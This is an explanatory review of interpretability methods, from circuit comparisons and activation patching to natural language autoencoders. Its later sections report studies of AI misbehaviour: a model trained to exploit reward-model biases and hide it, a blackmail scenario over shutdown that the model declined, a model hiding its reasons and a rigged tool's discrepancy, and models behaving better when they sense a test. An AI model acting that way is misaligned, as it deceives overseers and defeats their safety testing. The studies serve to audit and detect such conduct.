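Circuits can look different and still carry out the same computation, in which case the analysts would disagree less than they seem to. Makou and colleagues make the best case for this. They had five Pythia models copy sequences of words and extracted 75 circuits, varying how common the words were. Circuits that shared as few as 21 per cent of their connections performed equally well on each other's test data. In all but the smallest model, the connections found under at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the accuracy. Activations from runs on rare words also worked when the researchers swapped them into runs on common words, and vice versa.

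Mahale replies that the GPT-2 circuits can't be interchangeable, because they got different examples right. Their agreement was 0.015 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the four larger models agreed on 78 to 93 per cent of examples. This is weak evidence for a single mechanism, much weaker than the swapping experiment, because those circuits were right about 88 to 96 per cent of the time, and two circuits that accurate would agree on roughly 79 to 92 per cent of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated.

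The tasks and standards also differed. Copying is one of the simplest language tasks, and nearly all of the copying circuits kept at least 80 per cent of the model's accuracy. Many of Mahale's smallest circuits were right only about half the time. The two results are compatible if good circuits for a simple task tend to be versions of one mechanism, while a wide range of settings also produces many poor circuits.

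A list of neurons may correctly identify ones that matter to a model's answer without being the only explanation of that answer. In Cammarata's essay on neurons, removing 18 "Lion King" neurons from Qwen3-32B changes its answer to a riddle from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz didn't test those neurons, but ran similar experiments on three much smaller models, choosing 12 neurons for each question and trying all 4,096 subsets. Changing all 12 made the model prefer the other answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two subsets with no neuron in common were each enough to do the same. This happened more often when the model had been unsure of its answer, though Yavuz noticed that pattern only after seeing some of the data.

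### Explanations that get help from their surrogate

Looking for rival explanations is pointless if the scoring method gives almost any explanation a good score. Kumar and Ahuja found this problem in concept-based explanations, a popular way of explaining image models (*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, CVPR 2026). Such an explanation lists a few concepts, such as "wheel" or "window". Each concept is a direction in the model's activations and has a number for how important it is to each class. To score the explanation, researchers need a surrogate that turns the concepts back into the model's output.

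Some earlier surrogates did far more computation than a reader could. They rebuilt the model's activation from the concepts and ran the model's own last layer on the result. The surrogate in a method called ConceptSHAP used a small trained neural network for the rebuilding, with about a million parameters, which a person looking at the list of concepts doesn't have.

Kumar and Ahuja tested the scoring methods on explanations whose quality they knew in advance. One was perfect because it consisted of the last layer's weights. Another kept the right directions but had random importances, and a third was entirely random. The table shows how often the surrogate's top class matched the model's.

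| Scoring method | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP's | 9.02% | 9.02% | 97.6% |
| ICE's | 100% | 100% | 3.3% |
| SURF | 100% | 97.5% | 1.3% |

ConceptSHAP's method rated nonsense explanations above true ones. The method from ICE, another explanation technique, identified complete nonsense but did not use the importances, so it could not detect that they were random.

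SURF, short for Surrogate Faithfulness, is Kumar and Ahuja's remedy. Its surrogate has nothing to train:

```
score for a class = sum over its concepts of (importance × amount of the concept present)
```

Random importances scored 97.5 per cent on matching the model's top class, even with a simple surrogate, so this test is weak. SURF therefore also compares the outputs for every class. One of its two measures is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's probabilities and the surrogate's, so 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. If the model gives three classes 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the surrogate gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the error is (0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.3. Random importances had an error of 0.862 on this measure.

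By this standard, none of the seven existing methods that Kumar and Ahuja tested was faithful. On an object-recognition task, a method called MCD matched the model's top class for 99.4 per cent of images but had an error of 0.426. Sparse autoencoders had the lowest error, 0.195.

SURF works only on a model's last layer, where the model itself computes a weighted sum, so it can't show how the earlier layers led to "wheel". It is also still an agreement score, so two different sets of concepts that add up to the same outputs would tie, just as a and b tie with c and d.

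### Choosing among the survivors

Choosing the simplest of the remaining explanations is a sensible way to discard needless parts, but it may still leave more than one. The pairs in the four-unit network have the same number of units and connections, and the experimenters in the XOR series also found perfect circuits that were equally small but wired differently.

What counts as simple also depends on which parts the explanation uses. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of large components stay much the same across examples, but also across tasks. Circuits made of single neurons are specific to a task but vary between examples. Training also doesn't have to produce the simplest solution, and the simplest account of the four-unit network leaves out half of what the network does.

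A stricter test requires an explanation to match the network's internal states as well as its outputs, and this eliminates some rivals. In the XOR series, interventions on single units put circuit 34 slightly ahead of circuit 44. The next post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, reports a clearer lead for circuit 34 when the experimenters exchanged activations between runs on different inputs, treating the circuit as one block and the rest of the network as another. But circuit 34 was only a choice of units, and several ways of wiring those units together tied for the top score.

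Matching internal states also requires translating activations into the steps of the explanation, and the translation can create a match that doesn't reflect what the network computes. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm can be matched perfectly to any network if the translation can be as complicated as you like. In its experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random weights. The translation produced the match, much as the trained surrogate did for ConceptSHAP. Allowing only linear translations, which are weighted sums, makes such false matches harder to produce. But this restriction is right only if the network stores the information in that form, which needs its own evidence.

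People could also accept more than one explanation. Two explanations of a circuit needn't conflict, since one may just be more detailed than the other. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that different levels of abstraction give different valid interpretations. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues also consider the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if each is good enough for predicting and controlling the network.

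That is reasonable for an engineer who checks the predictions as they go, but "equally good" applies only to what someone has tested. The two explanations of the four-unit network make the same predictions until someone tries an input like (0, 2). They are less useful for controlling the network than for predicting its outputs. An engineer who believed that a and b compute XOR might remove them to stop the network from computing it, but every answer would stay the same because c and d would remain.

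Mahale suggests a rule for people who have to file or approve an explanation. The filer lists the analyses that a competent person could defend, runs them, and reports the share that lead to the most common claim. A regulator might require at least 80 per cent. For GPT-2 small the share was 41.1 per cent, so the claim would fail. The regulator does not have to decide which analysis is right, but a claim could still pass because all the listed methods share a mistake.

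## Changing the activation to test the claimed cause

Two explanations can both fit everything a network has done so far but predict different results if someone alters one of its activations. An explanation built from an ordinary run is bound to fit that run. But the altered run hasn't happened yet, so its result can't have been used to build the explanation. If the explanation correctly predicts that result, and the result could easily have been different, the explanation has support beyond the output it started from and is no longer circular.

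### Three ways to change an activation

The simplest intervention is ablation, or switching a part off. Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, built a tool for image models that does this with a slider, m, for each sparse autoencoder feature:

```
new activation = old activation × (1 + m)
```

At m = −1 the feature is off, at 0 it is unchanged, and at 1 it is twice as strong. In one example, a model for skin lesions misclassified a melanoma because the word "regular" lay across the picture. The feature that contributed most to the mistake responded to text, and switching it off corrected the answer.

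*Activation patching* replaces an activation with one from another input:

1. Run the model on a source input and save the activation of the part under test.
2. Run the model on a base input, but insert the saved activation when the run reaches that part.
3. Let the rest of the model finish, and compare its answer with the one the explanation predicts.

Suppose someone thinks a part of the model holds the country in questions about capitals. Copying that part's activation from a question about France into one about Italy should then change the model's answer from "Rome" to "Paris". This prediction is more specific than an ablation test's, because almost any wrong answer after ablation would fit the claim that the part matters.

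*Steering* pushes an activation along a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the activation itself:

```
new activation = old activation + strength × direction
```

The direction can come from a probe, a sparse autoencoder feature or even an edited written description of the activation.

| Procedure | If the output changes as predicted | If the output doesn't change |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | The output depends on this part under the conditions tested | The part may be idle, or another part may have made up for it |
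| Patching | The part carries something that differs between the two inputs, and later stages can use it | The part may be idle, its activation may be the same for both inputs, or other routes may outweigh it |
| Steering | This direction controls the output at the strengths tried | The push may be too weak, or in the wrong place or direction |

None of these results shows that someone has understood the model. Labarta and colleagues gave their tool to eight machine learning researchers and engineers, who had to correct two faults in CLIP. The model relied on written words over pictures, and it showed a gender bias when classifying people's jobs. All eight corrected both faults by steering, sometimes without having identified the fault or the feature responsible.

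### Swapping Texas for California

The best-known test of this kind is in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). They gave the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, and it continued with "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

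To find out, they trained a second network to imitate parts of the model using 30 million features. They used it to draw an *attribution graph*, a diagram of how strongly the features active on one prompt affected each other and the answer, and grouped related features by hand. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while "capital" features activated features for naming a capital. Together, the "Texas" and capital-naming features promoted "Austin". The graph also included a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin".

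All of this came from an imitation of the run that produced "Austin", so the researchers then altered the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital. The model then named other state capitals, mostly Albany and Sacramento. When the researchers suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model no longer answered with a capital.

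For the main test, they ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features represented California. Back in the Dallas prompt, they set the "Texas" features to minus twice their usual value and switched on the "California" ones. If "Texas" really was an intermediate step, the answer should change to "Sacramento". They did the same with four other places, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* reports these results:

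| City in the other prompt | Features inserted | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

The prediction was right all five times. A memorised sentence about Dallas can't explain "Constantinople", so this is good evidence that later stages of the model can take a place from these features and find its capital. Although the swapped features belong to the imitation, the answers came from the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that this keeps the test partly independent of the imitation, because an imitation that misrepresented the original would tend to predict effects that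 don't appear.

However, these were five variations on one prompt, not five separate questions. They also don't show how much the "Texas" step contributed to the original "Austin" answer, because the shortcut was also present and setting the "Texas" features to minus twice their value does more than remove them.

### How much of the model the graph captures

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published are successes, and even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

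The companion paper on the method gives some measurements (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*). Some are for Haiku and some for a smaller research model with 18 layers:

- In the smaller model, the imitation gave the same next word as the original for 50 per cent of prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence.
- In Haiku, the imitation rebuilt the activations with a normalised error of 21.7 per cent.
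- Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off.

To draw a graph for a particular prompt, the researchers add whatever the imitation missed as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. The imitation's output then matches the original's exactly. Any graph made this way would lead to the model's answer, so the fact that this one leads to "Austin" is not evidence that it is correct.

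The graphs also leave out how the model selects which earlier words to draw on. When Haiku picks option B, 1945, as the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows that it copied the letter from the correct option, but not how it identified that option.

Even the interventions are partly circular. Suppose the graph shows that feature A excites B, B excites C, and C promotes a word. According to Ameisen and colleagues, suppressing A is almost bound to weaken B, because the experiment uses the same fixed connections as the graph. The real test is whether C and the word also change. Such tests can fail. In one case, the graph suggested that activating an "unknown names" feature would make Haiku decline to answer, but Haiku did not decline.

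### When another part takes over

Ablation can make an important part look idle. Méloux and colleagues describe the "hydra effect", which McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023. Removing a part that had seemed important sometimes left a model's behaviour unchanged, because there was another route to the same answer. Here is a small invented example:

```
main   = x
backup = max(0, x − main)
output = main + backup
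```

If x is 5, the main part is 5, the backup is 0 and the output is 5. If someone sets the main part to zero, the backup rises to 5 and the output stays the same. Patching in a 2 from another input raises the backup to 3, and the output is still 5. The main part supplied the whole output in the ordinary run, but someone could easily conclude from these tests that it does nothing.

The two halves of the four-unit XOR network always run together, but this backup is inactive until something goes wrong, so ordinary activations won't reveal it. One remedy is to hold the backup at its ordinary value of 0 while removing the main part. The output then drops to 0, which shows what the main part contributed. Whether the model *needs* the main part is a separate question, and the plain ablation correctly showed that it doesn't.

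### A direction that works only during the test

The opposite mistake is to find an effect where the model has no such mechanism. Makelov and colleagues showed in 2023 that this can happen when researchers patch a direction, or subspace, and not a whole activation. Suppose some property of the input is either −1 or 1, and a network has three units:

```
u = the property     (no effect on the output)
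v = 0                (on every ordinary input)
w = the property
output = w + 2·v
```

A researcher patches only the diagonal direction between u and v, which weights the two units equally. The source input's u is 2 higher than the base input's, and the patch splits this difference, adding 1 to u and 1 to v.

| | u | v | w | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base input | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Source input | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
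| Base input after patching | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In ordinary runs, w alone determines the output, and the researcher never patched it. The patched network still gives exactly the source's output, because the patch used u to detect the property and the dormant unit v to change the output. This match makes the test seem to have found where the network keeps the property. Patching u and v separately exposes the mistake, because neither patch changes the output by itself.

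*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) summarises a reply to Makelov and colleagues in which Wu and colleagues argued that there is nothing inherently wrong with an intervention that uses directions with no effect on the output. That is a fair point about u. If the researcher had patched u and w together, including u would have done no harm and the conclusion would have been right. But the point doesn't justify the diagonal patch, which works only because v does something it never does in an ordinary run.

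Sutter and colleagues describe a version of the problem that needs no dormant unit. In their example, a language model correctly chooses between "is" and "are". They add a unit that is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one, which doesn't affect the model's answers because it has no outgoing connections. But a direction halfway between this unit and the one that controls the verb would pass a patching test for the absurd rule that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". They call such a combination a *parasite feature* and found examples in real models on tasks involving grammatical agreement and two-digit addition.

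### Altered and ordinary activations

After the diagonal patch, v was 1, a value it never has on an ordinary input. Large interventions often produce activations like this. In the Dallas experiment, the features are normally zero or positive, so minus twice the "Texas" value can't occur without intervention. A model in such a state may behave in ways that have little to do with how it usually works.

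Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of strengths somewhat ad hoc. They suspect that they need large ones because each intervention captures only part of the mechanism, which is plausible. In another experiment, the smaller model had to complete the acronym of "The National Digital Analytics Group". Reversing the sign of a feature that promoted the letter A had only a minor effect, which became clear only at five times that strength. The feature was the only one in its group, while a similar group for D had six, so the intervention may have missed part of the mechanism. But a reader who saw only the stronger result couldn't tell whether the mechanism was weak or the intervention was large enough to disrupt the model, so results at several strengths are more informative.

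Patching in a whole activation from a real input is less likely to cause this problem, but it still can, because the patched activation and the rest of the run may be an unusual combination even if each is ordinary on its own.

### Detecting a property and controlling it

The direction that best detects a property often isn't the best one for changing it. In the experiment by Tiwari and colleagues on deceptive answers, removing features that merely lined up with a truth probe had only a small effect. A little arithmetic shows one way this can happen. Suppose a model stores how positive a text is, s, and how formal it is, t, in two numbers:

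```
first  = s + t
second = t
```

The best detector for s is "first minus second", which recovers it exactly. Adding 1 to the first number alone raises s by 1 and leaves t unchanged. Pushing along the detector adds 1 to the first number and subtracts 1 from the second, which raises s by 2 and lowers t by 1. The text becomes more positive but also less formal, and if the model's output depends on formality, the effect of that drop will look like an effect of positivity.

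A model may use a property even if the probe's direction doesn't steer it, and if the direction does steer the model, something else may have caused the change. Labarta and colleagues cite earlier work in which only about 10 to 15 per cent of CLIP's sparse autoencoder features could be meaningfully steered. Any of the other features might still be an excellent detector.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

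Researchers sometimes test a whole algorithm, using a framework called causal abstraction. They swap an intermediate value between two runs of the algorithm, swap the corresponding activations between two runs of the network, and check whether the algorithm and the network give the same answer. The share of cases in which they agree is the *interchange-intervention accuracy*. To find which activations correspond to which value, researchers train a translation between the two.

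The proof in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a complicated enough translation can match any algorithm to any network rests on five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The algorithm's steps can be laid out in the order of the network's layers.
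5. The network gives the right answers for the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets the translation identify the input from the activation, and the third lets it pick an activation that leads to whatever answer the algorithm requires.

The fifth assumption didn't matter much in the experiments. The networks with random weights couldn't do the task, which was to choose between two names, as in the sentence about John and Mary. Some small trained models couldn't do it either, and a non-linear translation matched the algorithm to those too, though less closely.

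The theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, not that anyone could learn one from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. On a simpler task, the accuracy for one algorithm stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of translation the researchers tried, probably because even their most flexible one was too small.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) compares the theorem to decades-old arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a naive definition of computing, almost any physical object would count as running almost any program. The paper describes the mappings behind the theorem as gerrymandered and asks whether researchers should allow only a narrower class of translations.

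Translations are usually restricted to linear ones, and this makes a difference. In the largest Pythia model tested, linear translations came close to a perfect match only once training was complete, while a large non-linear one did so before training began. But Sutter and colleagues found their parasite features using linear translations, so these can produce false matches too. A restriction is therefore necessary, but a high score under it still needs other evidence.

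### What makes the test severe

A test is severe if a false explanation would probably fail it. The most important safeguard is to state the prediction before seeing the result. Lindsey and colleagues named and grouped their features before measuring the effects of changing them. But Ameisen and colleagues typically tried several layers and reported the one with the largest effect, which is a form of double dipping.

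An experiment on addition shows how easily people can explain a result after seeing it. Haiku correctly completed "36+59=" with 95, but answered 98 when Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a final 6. With the 6 gone, the model might have added the 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same reasoning, suppressing the 9 should give 92, since 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the first result.

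A second safeguard is to compare the intervention with a random one of equal size, because a large enough change to almost any activation can disrupt a model's behaviour. The comparison for steering is to add a vector of the same length in a random direction, and for ablation it is to remove the same number of randomly chosen, equally active features.

Making the same change in the wrong place can be an even better comparison. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and found features for "rabbit" active at the line break, before the second line began. They then suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and boosted the one for "green", at one position at a time. This affected the final word only when they did it at the line break. If the change had just disrupted the model in general, its effect would probably not have depended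 so much on position.

The third safeguard is to measure side effects. The people who used Labarta and colleagues' tool worried about ripple effects and whether a correction for one picture would carry over to others. A good test includes both questions whose answers should change and questions whose answers should stay the same. If the "California" features stand for a state, swapping them in should also change the model's answer for the largest city in the state containing Dallas from "Houston" to "Los Angeles", but the model should still answer "Paris" for the capital of France. If the answer about the largest city became "Sacramento" too, the features would be better described as an instruction to say "Sacramento".

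## Written descriptions trained to rebuild the activation

Explaining one prompt in the Dallas experiment required a trained imitation of the model, a graph, hand-made feature groups and several interventions. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is much more convenient because it turns an activation directly into a few short passages of English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, Anthropic, May 2026) introduced the method.

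Nobody knows in advance what an activation contains, so nobody can mark a written description of it right or wrong. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, explains that a description instead counts as good if a second model can use it to rebuild the activation. This makes the natural language autoencoder (NLA) the clearest case of an explanation judged by its agreement with what it explains.

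### The round trip

An NLA consists of two models, a verbalizer and a reconstructor. Both start as copies of the model under study, which itself stays fixed. One round trip has four steps:

1. Run the model under study on some text and save its activation at one word, in one layer. For the Claude models this was usually about two thirds of the way through.
2. Give the activation to the verbalizer. Its prompt asks for a description of a vector, and the activation takes the place of one of the words in that prompt. The verbalizer produces four or five short passages, under 500 tokens in all.
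3. Give the text, and nothing else, to the reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one the activation came from. Its own activation at the end of the text, after a fitted adjustment, is the rebuilt activation.
4. Subtract the rebuilt activation from the original number by number, square the differences and add them up.

Training tries to make the average of that last number, the loss, as small as possible:

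```
loss = average of ‖original activation − rebuilt activation‖²
```

If the original activation is (0.8, 0.6) and the rebuilt version is (0.6, 0.8), the squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, in which each step moves its output a little closer to the original. The verbalizer's output is words, which can't be adjusted by small amounts, so it learns by trial and error. Training makes it more likely to produce descriptions like those that led to small errors.

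Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

```
FVE = 1 − average squared error of the NLA
          -----------------------------------------------------------
          average squared error of always guessing the mean activation
```

If the NLA's average error is 0.08 and guessing the mean gives 0.32, the FVE is 1 − 0.08/0.32 = 0.75.

### Practising on summaries

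Unaltered copies of the model were a poor starting point. The verbalizer produced nonsense because it had never been given an activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore trained both the verbalizer and the reconstructor on summaries first. They cut off snippets of text at random points, saved the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise each snippet. The verbalizer learned to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

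Opus 4.5 never saw the activations. The researchers asked it what a language model reading the snippet must be "thinking about", and they admit that this was a leading question. The verbalizer therefore learned to describe a model's state from Opus 4.5's guesses about that state.

After this phase the FVE was typically 0.3 to 0.4, and further training on the reconstruction error raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. So a verbalizer that had only learned to imitate summaries of the input already reached about half of the final score. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the further training raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 and took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips.

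### Private codes and copied inputs

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the objective does not require a description to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation. It does not reward faithfulness either. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) observes that reconstruction quality is nevertheless used to test whether an explanation is faithful. The researchers feared that a useless text could get a high score in two ways.

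In the first, the verbalizer and reconstructor develop a private code. In early experiments without the practice phase, some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE went up. The practice phase prevents this at the start, and a penalty for drifting from the style learned there helps prevent it later.

To check for subtler codes, the researchers shuffled the passages within finished descriptions, paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, then ran the reconstructor again. These changes would break a code that depended on exact wording, but the FVE fell only slightly, and the drop didn't grow with training.

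That is good evidence against codes hidden in the wording, but it isn't evidence that the descriptions are true, because translating a false claim into French leaves it false. Two other rewrites did lower the FVE substantially, one that compressed the description to two or three sentences and one that removed contradictory claims. The researchers expected both results, since both rewrites remove information. But contradictory claims can't all be true, so unless the rewriting mostly removed the true ones, some of the information that helped the reconstructor was in false statements.

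The other worry is that descriptions could copy the input. The reconstructor contains the model's own early layers, so it could recompute the activation from a word-for-word copy. The score would be excellent, but the reader would learn nothing beyond the input. Complete copying is impossible because descriptions are limited to 500 tokens and the researchers trained on activations from longer texts. Descriptions sometimes quote the input, but they are not mostly quotations.

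The limit doesn't prevent the verbalizer from guessing at the input. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* describes an independent version of the method, in which Slava Chalnev found that the verbalizer often guessed. When a word problem had Alice giving apples to Bob, the description had Sarah giving away marbles. Yet Chalnev's descriptions were specific enough for the second model to pick the right activation out of 1,000 in 95.7 per cent of cases. A text can therefore identify an activation reliably without accurately describing even the input.

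### Tests with known answers

The score can't show whether descriptions are informative, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built five tests in which they could anticipate what an activation should contain. They then checked whether someone could get that information from the description. Results improved during training for all three Claude models they studied.

Some of the gains were small. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83 to 86 per cent on a classification test, so it had almost all of its ability on that test before the main training began. This NLA also had a lower FVE than those for two smaller models but did best on four of the five tests. The models differ in too many ways for a clean comparison, but FVE scores are clearly not comparable across models.

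These tests support claims of presence, meaning that the information can be read from the activation, but they don't show that the NLA is needed to find it. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the original input would probably score highly on all five.

Someone who already knows what to look for may do better with a probe. In Chalnev's smaller system, a probe identified the sentiment of a text 88.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for a reader of the descriptions. For sums with two-digit answers, a probe could always read the first digit from the activation, but the description contained it only 52 per cent of the time. So the activation may still contain something that the description doesn't mention.

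### Turning a rabbit into a mouse

For evidence of cause, the researchers returned to the couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Opus 4.6 tends to end the second line with "rabbit", and the description of its activation at the line break was full of rabbits. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions of the text through the reconstructor. They then steered the model with the difference, scaled to the size of the original activation:

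```
direction = rebuilt from edited text − rebuilt from original text
```

In one example, the ending changed from "a starving rabbit" to "a ferocious mouse". When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared from the completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some lines were garbled, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

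The model produced the new rhyme expected from the edit, which is evidence that the direction affects the output. It is weaker evidence that the verbalizer had correctly identified a plan, because the reconstructor might have produced a similar direction from two texts written by hand without looking at any activation. Lindsey and colleagues had also found "rabbit" features at the same line break in a smaller Claude model by a different method, which strengthens the case for a plan.

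The experiment also doesn't test most of the description. For example, the description contained an invented quotation about wearing a white jacket. This quotation was in both versions of the text, so it should largely have cancelled out in the subtraction.

A stricter test replaces the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained on the layer where the earlier study had located the planning. The test may have failed on Opus because the researchers used the wrong layer, the plan was spread over several tokens, or the reconstruction was too inaccurate.

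The result with the poem could simply mean that a direction made from the word "mouse" makes the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered with the difference, odd answers increased more than they did with a random direction. The edit hadn't mentioned odd numbers.

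The researchers take this as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker reading, in which the direction carries the content of the edit and the model responds as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalised. The evidence then supports the claim that the activation affects the choice, but doesn't show how. The activation could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and the same edit would affect any of these. Small changes to the prompt also altered the behaviour, and it appeared not to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

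### Why the model answered in Russian

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. One prompt that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but this did not seem to be the reason, because the descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They examined five such transcripts, each with a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the answer long before it began and hardly mentioned other foreign languages.

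This is an association between the activations and the output. It led the researchers to wonder whether someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English but left the answers in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to look for hints of a user's "real" language. The researchers searched the training data and found examples of this kind.

The search could have found nothing, so the examples it found are better support than any reconstruction score. They support the hypothesis about the training data more than they support any particular description, and a puzzled engineer might have searched for mismatched languages without the descriptions. Finding the examples doesn't prove that they caused the behaviour. Retraining the model without them would test that directly.

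In another case, Opus 4.6 had to use a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that. An attribution graph supported this account, and the claim about mechanism rests on that graph. The researchers recommend using NLAs to generate hypotheses quickly and slower methods to test them.

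### Whether the model thinks it is being tested

Safety tests are less informative if a model recognises them and behaves better than usual. In one test, Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer who was going to shut it down. It declined, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

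Nobody can look up what the model believed, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues altered the conditions in three ways that ought to change the belief, and checked whether the descriptions changed too:

- **Tests and real use.** They described the activations at 50 random tokens in each transcript, and counted the transcript as aware if any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5 per cent of transcripts were aware in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its own output. Anthropic gives figures of 26 per cent for a well-known set of coding problems, SWE-bench Verified, and under 1 per cent for real conversations.
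- **Steering.** They pushed the activations along a direction obtained from prompts which state that the model is being tested. Measured awareness rose in all six evaluations they tried, and it fell when they pushed the other way.
- **Realism.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests, for instance by turning an exam question about a chemical into a message from someone in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, though several of the differences were within the noise.

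All three results fit the prediction, and together they are solid evidence that the descriptions are associated with test-like conditions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* points out that the results don't show the model *believes* it is being tested. An activation that represented artificial wording or a benchmark's format would change in the same way.

The verbalizer could also be recognising the test when the original model did not. It is a copy of Opus 4.6 and can recognise famous benchmarks, so it might infer a question's source from an activation that contained only the question's topic and format. The researchers speculate that a single activation gives it little material for such inferences. Steering doesn't rule out this possibility, because the researchers added a direction associated with tests before finding references to tests. The result is a useful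 check that the NLA can detect such a direction, but it doesn't show that the direction was active beforehand.

The researchers recommend using the percentages only for comparisons, not as estimates of how often the model suspects a test. Each transcript has 50 descriptions, so even a small error rate can inflate the figures. If each description had an independent 1 per cent chance of mentioning a test by mistake, about 40 per cent of transcripts would count as aware. The method can also miss awareness. In the blackmail test, it found less awareness than the model had openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens rarely fell near the relevant sentences.

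Anthropic used a verbalizer in the same way in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), which reports on the model's safety testing. It found signs of awareness, spoken or unspoken, in 7.6 per cent of the model's turns in simulated audits, and unspoken signs in about 0.3 per cent of turns in real coding sessions. A probe built to detect the same thing agreed only weakly with the verbalizer. Anthropic calls the probe somewhat noisy, but agreement this weak means that at least one of the two measures awareness badly.

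The system card contains some causal evidence. Suppressing directions related to testing and monitoring in an early version of Mythos Preview moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while suppressing random directions had smaller effects or no clear effects. But the testing and monitoring directions came from contrasting pairs of prompts, so the result doesn't validate the verbalizer's descriptions.

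### Auditing a deliberately misaligned model

The most practical test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that researchers had trained on invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. According to the documents, the study listed 52 biases in these systems, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and hide that it was doing so.

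An AI agent then had to find the reason for the model's odd behaviour, and it succeeded only if it established that the model knew it was exploiting documented biases. According to Anthropic, agents without access to the training data succeeded between 12 and 15 per cent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 per cent without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The researchers had trained the NLA only on general text that didn't mention the study.

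The researchers had planted the answer, so the result is real evidence that descriptions can reveal hidden information. It supports the claim that the information was present, though it may not all have been in the activation. The verbalizer started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its weights also contained the invented study. It might have read only "chocolate in a recipe" from the activation and supplied the rest from its weights.

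However, NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models, which would be odd if the verbalizer could always make the connection on its own. Either source is useful to an auditor, because both come from the misaligned model. Which one it was matters more to someone who wants to know what the model was representing when it added the chocolate.

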